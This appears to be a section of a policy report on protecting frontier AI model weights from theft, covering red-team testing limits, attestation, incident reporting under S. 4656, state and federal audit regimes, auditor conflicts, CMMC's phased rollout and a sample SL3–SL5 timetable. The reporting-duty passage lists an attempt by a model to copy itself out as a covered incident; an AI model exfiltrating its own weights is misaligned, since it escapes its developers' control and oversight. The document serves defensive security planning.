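A failed test attack proves much less than a successful one. Suppose a ten-person team has one chance in a thousand of finding a way in during each month of work. A two-month test will then find no way in 99.8 percent of the time. A state that assigns a hundred such teams for three years gets 3,600 team-months of work, and at the same odds it has about a 97 percent chance of getting in. This estimate is too high in one respect, because real teams would duplicate some of each other's work. But the state also has tools the testers have never seen, and it can bribe an engineer, threaten his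 family or tamper with equipment at the factory, most of which a test team can't lawfully do.

The developer can partly close the gap between testers and a state attacker by giving the testers access that a state might already have obtained, for example the network plans, an administrator's password and a desk inside the building. Testers can also attack each layer of defence separately, with the layers outside it switched off. If the data cap still holds when they control every ordinary computer in the enclave, that is useful evidence that it would hold against a strong attacker, although the test doesn't cover flaws in the cap's own hardware that only a state knows about.

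Continuous monitoring can detect changes made at a site after an inspection. The most promising form is attestation, in which a chip uses a key built into its hardware to sign a record of the software it started with. An outsider can verify the signature without trusting the computer around the chip, so an auditor can check every chip all year instead of a sample. But attestation shows only that approved software is running. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine individually approved operations to get data out, and that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. An administrator who steals the weights may also be able to edit ordinary logs, so a copy of the logs should go straight to a machine that the administrators don't control.

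Incident reports are the only evidence of how the defences performed against real attackers, but a year without any is ambiguous. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer with excellent security and one that never notices thefts would both report none. An auditor can tell them apart by staging harmless attempts without warning the staff on duty. If the staff notice all of 20 staged attempts, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that they catch at least 86 percent of attempts of that kind. This result doesn't cover less obvious methods, which a skilled thief would use.

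### A duty to report theft

Reports are useful to an authority only if developers have to make them. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate on 2 June 2026, would require some defence contractors to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Defense within 72 hours of discovering it. Covered incidents would include theft of model weights, unauthorised access to them, an attempt by a model to copy itself out, and tampering with checkpoints or training data. The department would pass the report to the NSA's AI security centre, among others, and notify the armed services committees of Congress within seven days.

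S. 4656 would cover more models than Section 1513, which is limited to AI that the department acquires. The duty to report would extend to any model the contractor develops or hosts, so a company that sold the department last year's model would have to report the theft of its unreleased successor. Developers without a defence contract would not have to report, and neither would contractors whose models the Secretary had not designated as frontier models.

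The reporting deadlines need clarifying. A company would have 72 hours to report "credible evidence" of a material vulnerability related to theft, but seven days to report the discovery of a material vulnerability that could permit "extraction" of a model. A flaw in the security protecting the weights seems to fit both categories. The guidance that the Secretary would have to issue within 90 days could settle this, preferably by choosing 72 hours, since thieves can copy the weights before the company files its report.

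The bill would not set a minimum level of protection for the weights. It would help auditing mainly because officials would learn which controls had failed in practice and could then correct the list that every other auditor uses.

### Who does the checking

Under the draft SL5 standard, the developer's chief security officer, or the site's security manager, would accredit the secure building. This person knows the site well, can check it every day and isn't another outsider who needs access. But the same company pays for the accreditation and for any delay if the building fails. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. It probably doesn't at SL5, where a single overlooked fault may be worth a billion dollars to an attacker. Self-certification is fine as a first check before one by someone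 outside the company.

Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). They must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

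The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act and whether its internal controls for doing so are sound. The main obligation, as summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), is to publish and follow a framework that covers cybersecurity among other things. The developer writes that framework, so if it promises SL2 for a model that needs SL4, and delivers SL2, it can expect a clean audit on that point. Audits are also annual, so a model that needs protection for ten months has about a one in six chance of going through that whole period without one.

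California has instead regulated the auditors. AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), and creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, SB 813, sets out how outside organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law. An early draft of AB 1405 also barred conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, neither California nor New York required a similar audit. Registered auditors need not know anything about shielded rooms or tamper-resistant chips, so an authority would have to test that knowledge separately.

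At the federal level, auditing is based on a voluntary agreement. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in early December the companies set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for their controls. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards are ready.

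Each company also picks its own auditor and method. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so a pass at one company can't be compared with a pass at another. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. This is a good question, though she has a commercial interest in the answer because she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments. A more basic problem for preventing theft is that the Accord's controls are meant to monitor what models can do and how they behave, so a company could satisfy all of them while keeping its weights on a poorly guarded server.

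Evaluators who work inside a company see more than visitors do. Over several weeks, for example, they will notice a door that staff prop open for deliveries. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire "deep access" to its internal models and systems. Depending on the evaluation, this can include checkpoints, source code, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers. But these firms are studying whether models misbehave and whether safeguards catch it, and nobody has asked them to check OpenAI's security. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes part of its work closer to consulting than to auditing.

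*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes federal examiners, who could have the same view from inside without depending on the developer for their pay. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* gives a practical reason to start with the government, which is that an independent private market for this kind of assurance doesn't exist yet and will take time to develop. Officials would have to do the work first and gradually hand it over to government-approved private firms. ARI is mostly concerned with safety, though, and ordinary computer security already has a large, long-established audit industry. It would make sense to let private auditors check SL2 and SL3 now, and to keep SL4 and SL5 for examiners who can read intelligence about the attackers.

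### Auditors as a weak point

Private auditors may be reluctant to fail a developer. There are only about five leading developers, so a firm that fails one may lose a fifth of its possible clients and deter the others from hiring it. The authority can reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor itself, charging the developer the fee, and changing the firm every few years. It should also bar the firm from selling advice to any developer it audits, since people rarely report faults in a system they designed.

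Finding qualified auditors is harder than paying them. Suppose ten sites need SL4 or SL5 audits twice a year, and each audit takes 12 people eight weeks. That is 1,920 person-weeks a year, or about 42 full-time staff. The number is small, but each auditor should have a security clearance and understand AI hardware, and developers would pay most of them more than an audit firm would. Audit firms may need the government's help with vetting as much as developers do. Without it, the auditors may be less thoroughly vetted than the people they inspect.

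The draft standard's escort rule would apply to auditors too. This protects the weights, but it also lets the escort choose where the auditors go. At least a few of the auditors therefore need the top internal clearance, so that they can inspect the site without an escort.

A thief might also target the auditors. A firm that audits all five developers would hold plans of their defences and lists of unrepaired faults, possibly on an office network that barely meets SL2. The fault list for an SL5 site needs SL5 protection, and the simplest way to provide that is to keep the list on site. Auditors can work on the developer's machines, leave their notes there and take away only the verdict.

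Auditors who check security also don't need the weights. OpenAI's evaluators ask for checkpoints because they study what the models do, but a dummy file of the same size is just as good for testing whether someone can get a file out of the building. An authority should write this into the rules, because otherwise "full access for auditors" will eventually come to include another copy of the weights.

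### When a check fails during a training run

Suppose the auditors find on day 20 of a 42-day run that a forgotten maintenance line bypasses the data cap. The developer should first disconnect the line, cancel any access that nobody can account for, and delete spare copies of the checkpoints, all within hours. These steps come first because stopping the run wouldn't protect the checkpoints already on disk. The authority can then decide with less urgency what to do about the run.

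If the fault has been repaired and the failed test now passes, training can continue. If the repair will take longer, pausing is often worth the money. With 50,000 chips at an invented price of $2 an hour each, a ten-day pause wastes at most $24 million. If a theft would do $10 billion of harm, the pause is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of theft by about a quarter of a percentage point. But the developer could lose its lead during a pause of several months. If the building itself is unsuitable, the developer should encrypt the latest checkpoint, lock it away and move the run. The authority might reasonably let less sensitive work use the chips in the meantime.

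Missing paperwork doesn't justify any of this. A developer that hasn't updated its visitor list, for example, should get a deadline and keep training. The authority should agree on these grades of failure with the developer before the run starts, since an official who has to improvise while $2.4 million a day goes to waste will be tempted to call every fault minor.

Evidence that someone has taken a checkpoint calls for a report within 72 hours. Protection should continue, because the thief has the model as it was on day 20 and the finished one will be better. The authority should raise the required security level for the rest of the run if the theft shows that it had underestimated the attacker.

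If the intruder could have changed the weights, the developer has to go back to a checkpoint from before the fault appeared. If the maintenance line went live on day 12, the developer would have to repeat eight days of training, about 19 percent of the run. The developer must also have kept an old checkpoint, which conflicts with the advice to delete spare copies. Keeping one encrypted copy on a drive in a vault is a sensible compromise if the auditors check the vault too.

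Engineers will notice most faults long before the next audit. A developer that promptly reports its own fault should therefore get more time to repair it and a smaller fine, or none. If reporting a fault stops the training run, and hiding it brings no penalty until an auditor happens to find it, some managers will hide it.

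## Phasing the requirements in

No developer could meet all of these requirements on the day a law took effect, because some of the protections take years to build. An authority can start with few models, a low security level, light checking or voluntary compliance, and tighten the requirements later.

The most important decision is which models to cover first. It is better to start by properly protecting the two or three models furthest ahead of anything people can download than by requiring SL2 for every model above 10^26 FLOP. The broader requirement would create work for dozens of projects, yet it would protect the one model a foreign intelligence service wants only from ordinary professional hackers.

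The required level can rise in steps, since SL3 keeps out crime syndicates even though a state could still get in. But each step must cover every copy of a model at the same time, or a thief will take whichever copy is still at the lower level.

Developers can assess their own compliance at first, with outside auditors taking over as more auditors qualify. A voluntary period also helps, because developers find the faults in a standard by using it. They will take this period more seriously if they know when it ends. Data Center Frontier's *ISE Expo 2026* describes a similar plan for DCE 9000, a certification for data centres. The certification would start as voluntary, and one speaker suggested that large customers such as Google could set a date by which their suppliers must have it.

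### Deadlines set by date or by capability

An authority can start a stage of the requirements either on a fixed date or when models reach a given ability. A fixed date lets builders, chip makers and auditors plan. But if AI progresses faster than expected, dangerous models arrive before the date and have weaker protection until then. If progress is slower, developers pay for protection that no model needs yet, and they will press the government to drop the scheme.

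A capability deadline, which takes effect when a model gains a specified ability, keeps developers from paying for stronger security too early, because they stay at the lower level while progress is slow. It fails when progress is fast, since a model may gain that ability long before anyone can finish a secure building. Even when progress is slow, a developer with no date to meet may put off preparing altogether.

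The authority could allow time for preparation by setting the trigger below the level of ability that worries it. The longer preparation takes, the lower the trigger needs to be. For example, protection might have to be ready when models can complete hacking tasks that take a human expert 12 hours. The table applies AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for task length to this example.

| Time needed to prepare | Trigger if task length doubles every 8 months | Trigger if it doubles every 4.7 months |
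|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9.3 hours | 7.7 hours |
| 6 months | 7.1 hours | 5 hours |
| 12 months | 4.2 hours | 2 hours |
| 30 months | 54 minutes | 9 minutes |

It makes sense to set dates for whatever takes years to build, and to use capability triggers for restrictions that a developer can switch on within months. A trigger can realistically give six months' notice, because a model that completes tasks of five to seven hours is clearly getting close to dangerous. Thirty months' notice is unrealistic because the authority would have to order a secure building once a model could do a nine-minute task, when nobody could tell which of its successors would be dangerous or when.

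### What has to start years ahead

The SL5 Task Force, the industry group behind the draft SL5 standard, takes a similar approach. It began work in March 2025 and wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. According to Thiergart and colleagues, a laboratory should then be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts this at three to six months. It also warns that, on the default path, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

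Six months is enough only if the building, chips and vetted staff are already in place. The draft standard gives no timeline for any of them, so the periods below are rough estimates.

| Part of the protection | When to start | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded building | Two to three years ahead | The shielding and unbroken walls have to go in during construction |
| Chip security features | Several years ahead | Designers have to include them before the design goes to the factory |
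| Staff vetting | A year or more ahead | Interviews and checks take time, and some people will fail them |
| Data cap and isolated enclave | Six to twelve months ahead | Engineers can install them in an existing building, but have to rearrange the work around them |
| Two-person approval for sensitive operations | Weeks to months ahead | It needs software and training, but no construction |
| Deleting spare copies, cutting access | Days ahead | The developer can do it with the staff and tools it has |

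Chips are the hardest item to speed up, because a developer has to tell chip makers what it needs while they are still planning the design. One missing feature is a defence against attackers who combine approved operations to get data out. A developer could partly make up for its absence by allowing only a small set of programs that it has verified in advance, both individually and in combination. That avoids waiting for a new chip but makes the engineering more complicated.

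Vetting is easier to start early because it doesn't depend on a building. Under the draft standard, every employee fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For the two most sensitive tiers, the company also interviews the employee and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. A company could begin vetting now for the few dozen people who will need direct access to the weights. If some of them are still being vetted when the work starts, the draft allows them provisional access with extra controls.

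### Nevo's national sprint

A company can't do all of this alone. In 2025 the think tank IFP published Nevo's proposal for a national effort in which the White House would coordinate the defence, energy and commerce departments, the intelligence agencies and others over two to three years. The aim is to make SL5 available if the country needs it, without requiring anyone to use it immediately.

The NSA and CISA would help developers search their code for weaknesses, and DARPA, the defence department's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and prove mathematically that it works as intended. The government would share anti-tampering technology with chip makers and trace where AI hardware comes from. Agencies would develop ways to screen AI staff, which may require changes to employment law. Once protections exist, government teams would attack important AI systems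 every quarter, using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. These attacks would give auditors much better evidence about SL5 than a commercial test can.

Nevo proposes three steps for buildings. Agencies would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, including whether they could convert an existing one. They would then build small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. Finally, the government would own full-scale sites and operate them with private partners, much as it does with the Energy Department's laboratories. The tens of billions of dollars cover these full-scale sites, and Nevo gives no price for the rest.

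Nevo also gives no dates for the steps. A sprint that began in 2025 would have ended in 2027 or 2028, but that looks optimistic for the buildings. If the study takes six months, the pilot a year and construction 30 months, doing them in sequence would take four years. To finish on time, the government would have to choose sites and order equipment while the pilot was still running, and accept that it might have to change the design. But he says each action is worth taking on its own, so agencies needn't wait for the whole programme.

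### Working back from March 2028

OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. If an SL5 facility takes 30 months to build, work should have begun in September 2025 for it to be ready by then. Nobody has built such a facility, so the 30 months is an assumption, the midpoint of Nevo's estimate of two to three years for the whole effort. The start date would be March 2026 for a 24-month build and March 2025 for a 36-month build.

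All three dates have passed. If work starts in January 2027, the facility will be ready between January 2029 and January 2030. The middle estimate is July 2029, 16 months after OpenAI's target.

Even March 2028 is too late if the developer wants every checkpoint protected. If training starts in September 2027, a 30-month project should have begun in March 2025, the month the task force started work.

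Ordinary data centres suggest how the schedule could slip. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between finishing the roof and starting operation, so a building due to open in March 2028 would need its roof by early October 2027. Fitting out can take longer. In Futurum Group's *62% of Data Center Semiconductor Buyers Take 4 or More Months* (2026), a survey of 824 decision makers, 61.8 percent needed at least four months to get useful output from a cluster of AI chips after buying it. Data Center Frontier quotes a speaker who said in August 2026 that delivery schedules were full for the next three years. SemiAnalysis, which tracks data centre construction, reports that one site has slipped to 2029 while others are on time. A shielded building with vetted workers is unlikely to be finished quickly, unless Nevo's feasibility study finds an existing site that engineers can convert.

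A developer can cover part of the gap with interim measures. Within weeks it can delete spare copies, cut the number of people with access and require two people to approve anything sensitive. By autumn 2027 it could put the most important training run in an enclave in an existing building, with a data cap and shielded racks, which are easier to add than shielded walls.

When training ends, the developer could move the model to one of Nevo's pilot sites, which he also intends as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be critical. If nobody needs to run the model yet, keeping an encrypted copy in a vault is even safer.

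These measures are weakest against people who can get into the building and against hardware that someone altered before delivery. They would still help considerably. If the yearly chance of theft were 20 percent without them and 10 percent with them (both figures are invented), the chance of theft over 16 months would fall from about 26 percent to 13 percent.

### The Pentagon's move from self-assessment to outside checks

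The US defence department has tried to phase in security checks for its contractors through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. CMMC protects sensitive but unclassified government information rather than model weights, although Congress wants the AI security framework in section 1513 to build on it. At Level 1, contractors assess themselves every year. At Level 2, which has 110 controls, they either assess themselves or hire an accredited firm to do it every three years. At Level 3, the department does the assessment.

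The department introduced the programme in 2020, but the first phase, based on self-assessment, began only on 10 November 2025. The department planned four phases, according to Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*. Contracts would have begun requiring outside assessments on 10 November 2026, with a third phase a year later. Despite this slow start, many contractors were still unprepared, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026).

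Assessors were also scarce. *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026) reports that about 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification, but only 92 firms were authorised to assess them in December 2025. If every contractor hired a firm once every three years, each firm would have to complete about 290 assessments a year, more than one every working day. The department had no documented plan for a shortage, according to *More CMMC Concerns Highlighted In The New GAO Report* (Gotthelf, 2026).

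By May 2026 there were 103 firms. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) quotes an industry executive's estimate that about 1 percent of the contractors that needed Level 2 certification had it.

On 13 July 2026, the Department of War suspended the second phase, four months before it was due to begin. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blames compliance costs for driving innovative companies out of defence work. Cohen Seglias' *The Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* says officials had to remove outside and government assessments even from contracts that already required them. Self-assessments and some government-led assessments continue.

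SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of about 1,100 responses from industry supported the pause. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term reforms in late October. The second phase was still on hold when Congress held a hearing on 18 November.

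The complaints about cost apply only partly to AI developers. One witness at the hearing said his five-person company was quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass a Level 2 assessment, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford far more than that. The leading AI developers also need far fewer audits than 80,000 contractors do, though each audit requires rarer skills.

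The complaint about scope applies fully to AI. Witnesses said that when the government marks information unclearly, companies secure whole systems to protect a small part of the information on them. A designation should therefore list exactly which files, machines and people the duties cover. If an authority just told a developer to "protect the model", the developer would have to guess what to secure and would overspend in the same way.

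Suspending a deadline at the last moment also penalises companies that prepared early, and more of them will wait next time. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which 21.9 percent of contractors said they had delayed or significantly slowed their efforts. The other 78.2 percent were continuing or already had certification. But the survey came from Redspin, which carries out assessments, and its respondents are probably keener on certification than most contractors.

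The Cyber AB, which authorises the assessors, told the department that self-assessment had already failed in the defence industry. It has an obvious interest in outside assessments, but its warning deserves attention because a developer that overstates its security puts other people at risk as well as itself. Self-assessment is a reasonable first stage only if the law already sets the date when outside assessment replaces it, as Illinois's law does for audits.

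CMMC's rules on late repairs and existing contracts would also need to change. USFCR's *CMMC in 2026*, a blog by a company that sells services to contractors, says that a contractor with certain gaps at Level 2 could get conditional status and 180 days to close them. Under that rule, a model that needs ten months of protection could spend more than half of that time with a known gap.

The blog also says that existing contracts could come under the rules when the department renewed or modified them. That works for contracts, but a developer may never modify a finished set of weights, so the rules might never apply to it.

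### The EU's dates and older models

The EU has kept to the AI Act's dates for general-purpose models so far. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for new models began on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Act called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began. A developer that had waited for the Code before designing its security could not have built much in that time. The year without fines made the delay less harmful, but during that year a developer with poor security had little to fear from the Commission.

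The extra time for older models makes sense for some duties. For example, a developer may need months to reconstruct records of how it trained a model in 2023. Extra time makes much less sense for protecting weights, since the developer can move a file to a safer server without knowing its full history.

Suppose a developer released a leading closed model on 1 July 2025. If open models took four to seven months to match it, they had done so by February 2026. The duty to secure the closed model applies only from August 2027, about a year and a half after its theft stopped mattering. If the developer had released the same model five weeks later, the duty would have applied from the day of release. A long exemption based on release dates can therefore cover the whole period when protection is useful, and it gives developers a reason to hurry a release.

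An authority should base its requirements for existing models on what a thief would gain by stealing them today. If no downloadable model matches an existing one in capability, the developer should list every copy of the existing model within 30 days and bring them all up to the required security level within 90. If a downloadable model does match it but customers still use the existing model, protection against tampering is enough. For a retired model, the developer can delete the weights or keep one encrypted copy offline.

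### A sample timetable

This timetable is only an illustration. It assumes that work on a secure site starts in January 2027 and takes 30 months. It also assumes that a law takes effect in July 2027, which is optimistic.

| Stage | Planned date | Condition for starting | What the developer does | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | January 2027 | The government or a developer agrees to pay | Starts an SL5 site, specifies secure chips, vets staff and lists every copy of its leading models | The developer |
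| SL3 | July 2027 | The law is in force and the list of controls has been public for three months | Protects every copy of each designated model, including older ones still worth stealing | The developer at first, then an outside auditor within six months |
| SL4 | July 2028 | A model crosses the capability threshold for SL4 | Moves every copy to an SL4 site within 90 days | Government examiners |
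| SL5 | July 2029 | A planned run has at least a 10 percent chance of producing a model that can automate AI research | Activates SL5 within six months, before the run starts | Government examiners based at the site |

For SL4 and SL5, the site has to be ready by the date, but a developer has to use it only once a model meets the condition. If a model meets the condition before then, its developer applies the interim measures immediately and the authority records what is missing. This may happen with SL4 on the law's first day, since OpenAI already classes Astra as Critical for hacking. If no model has met the condition by the date, the site stays ready but nobody has to work under its restrictions. If a shortage of auditors delays the audit, the developer still has to meet the requirements and sends its evidence to the authority in the meantime.

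Now suppose progress is fast and OpenAI meets its target, with training from September 2027 to March 2028. The run would take place under SL3 and the interim measures, the finished model would move to an SL4 site in July 2028, and SL5 protection would follow a year later. By then the model would have been exposed to the best state attackers for 22 months, counting from the first checkpoints. The timetable fails this test, and so would any other starting in January 2027, unless engineers could convert an existing building in about eight months. But the government would at least know about the gap in 2027 rather than after a theft.

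In a slow case, the first such run starts in January 2034, four and a half years after the SL5 site is ready. A law that required SL5 from July 2029 regardless of capability would then waste $13.5 billion, at the earlier invented figure of $3 billion a year for moving from SL4 to SL5. Keeping the site in reserve would be much cheaper. If the secure features added $2 billion to the building's cost and financing cost 5 percent a year, the wait would cost about $450 million, plus maintenance and repeated vetting.

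In that case, the developer should avoid buying the chips early, because they would be several generations old by 2034. It could use the building for ordinary work, but examiners would have to inspect the building again before anyone brought in a designated model.

A long wait would also give opponents years to argue that the site was a waste, and CMMC shows that a government can quickly drop a requirement that companies resent. The authority could reduce that risk by approving one full-scale site at first and deciding whether to approve more after the pilot, when it would know more about the cost and the pace of AI progress.
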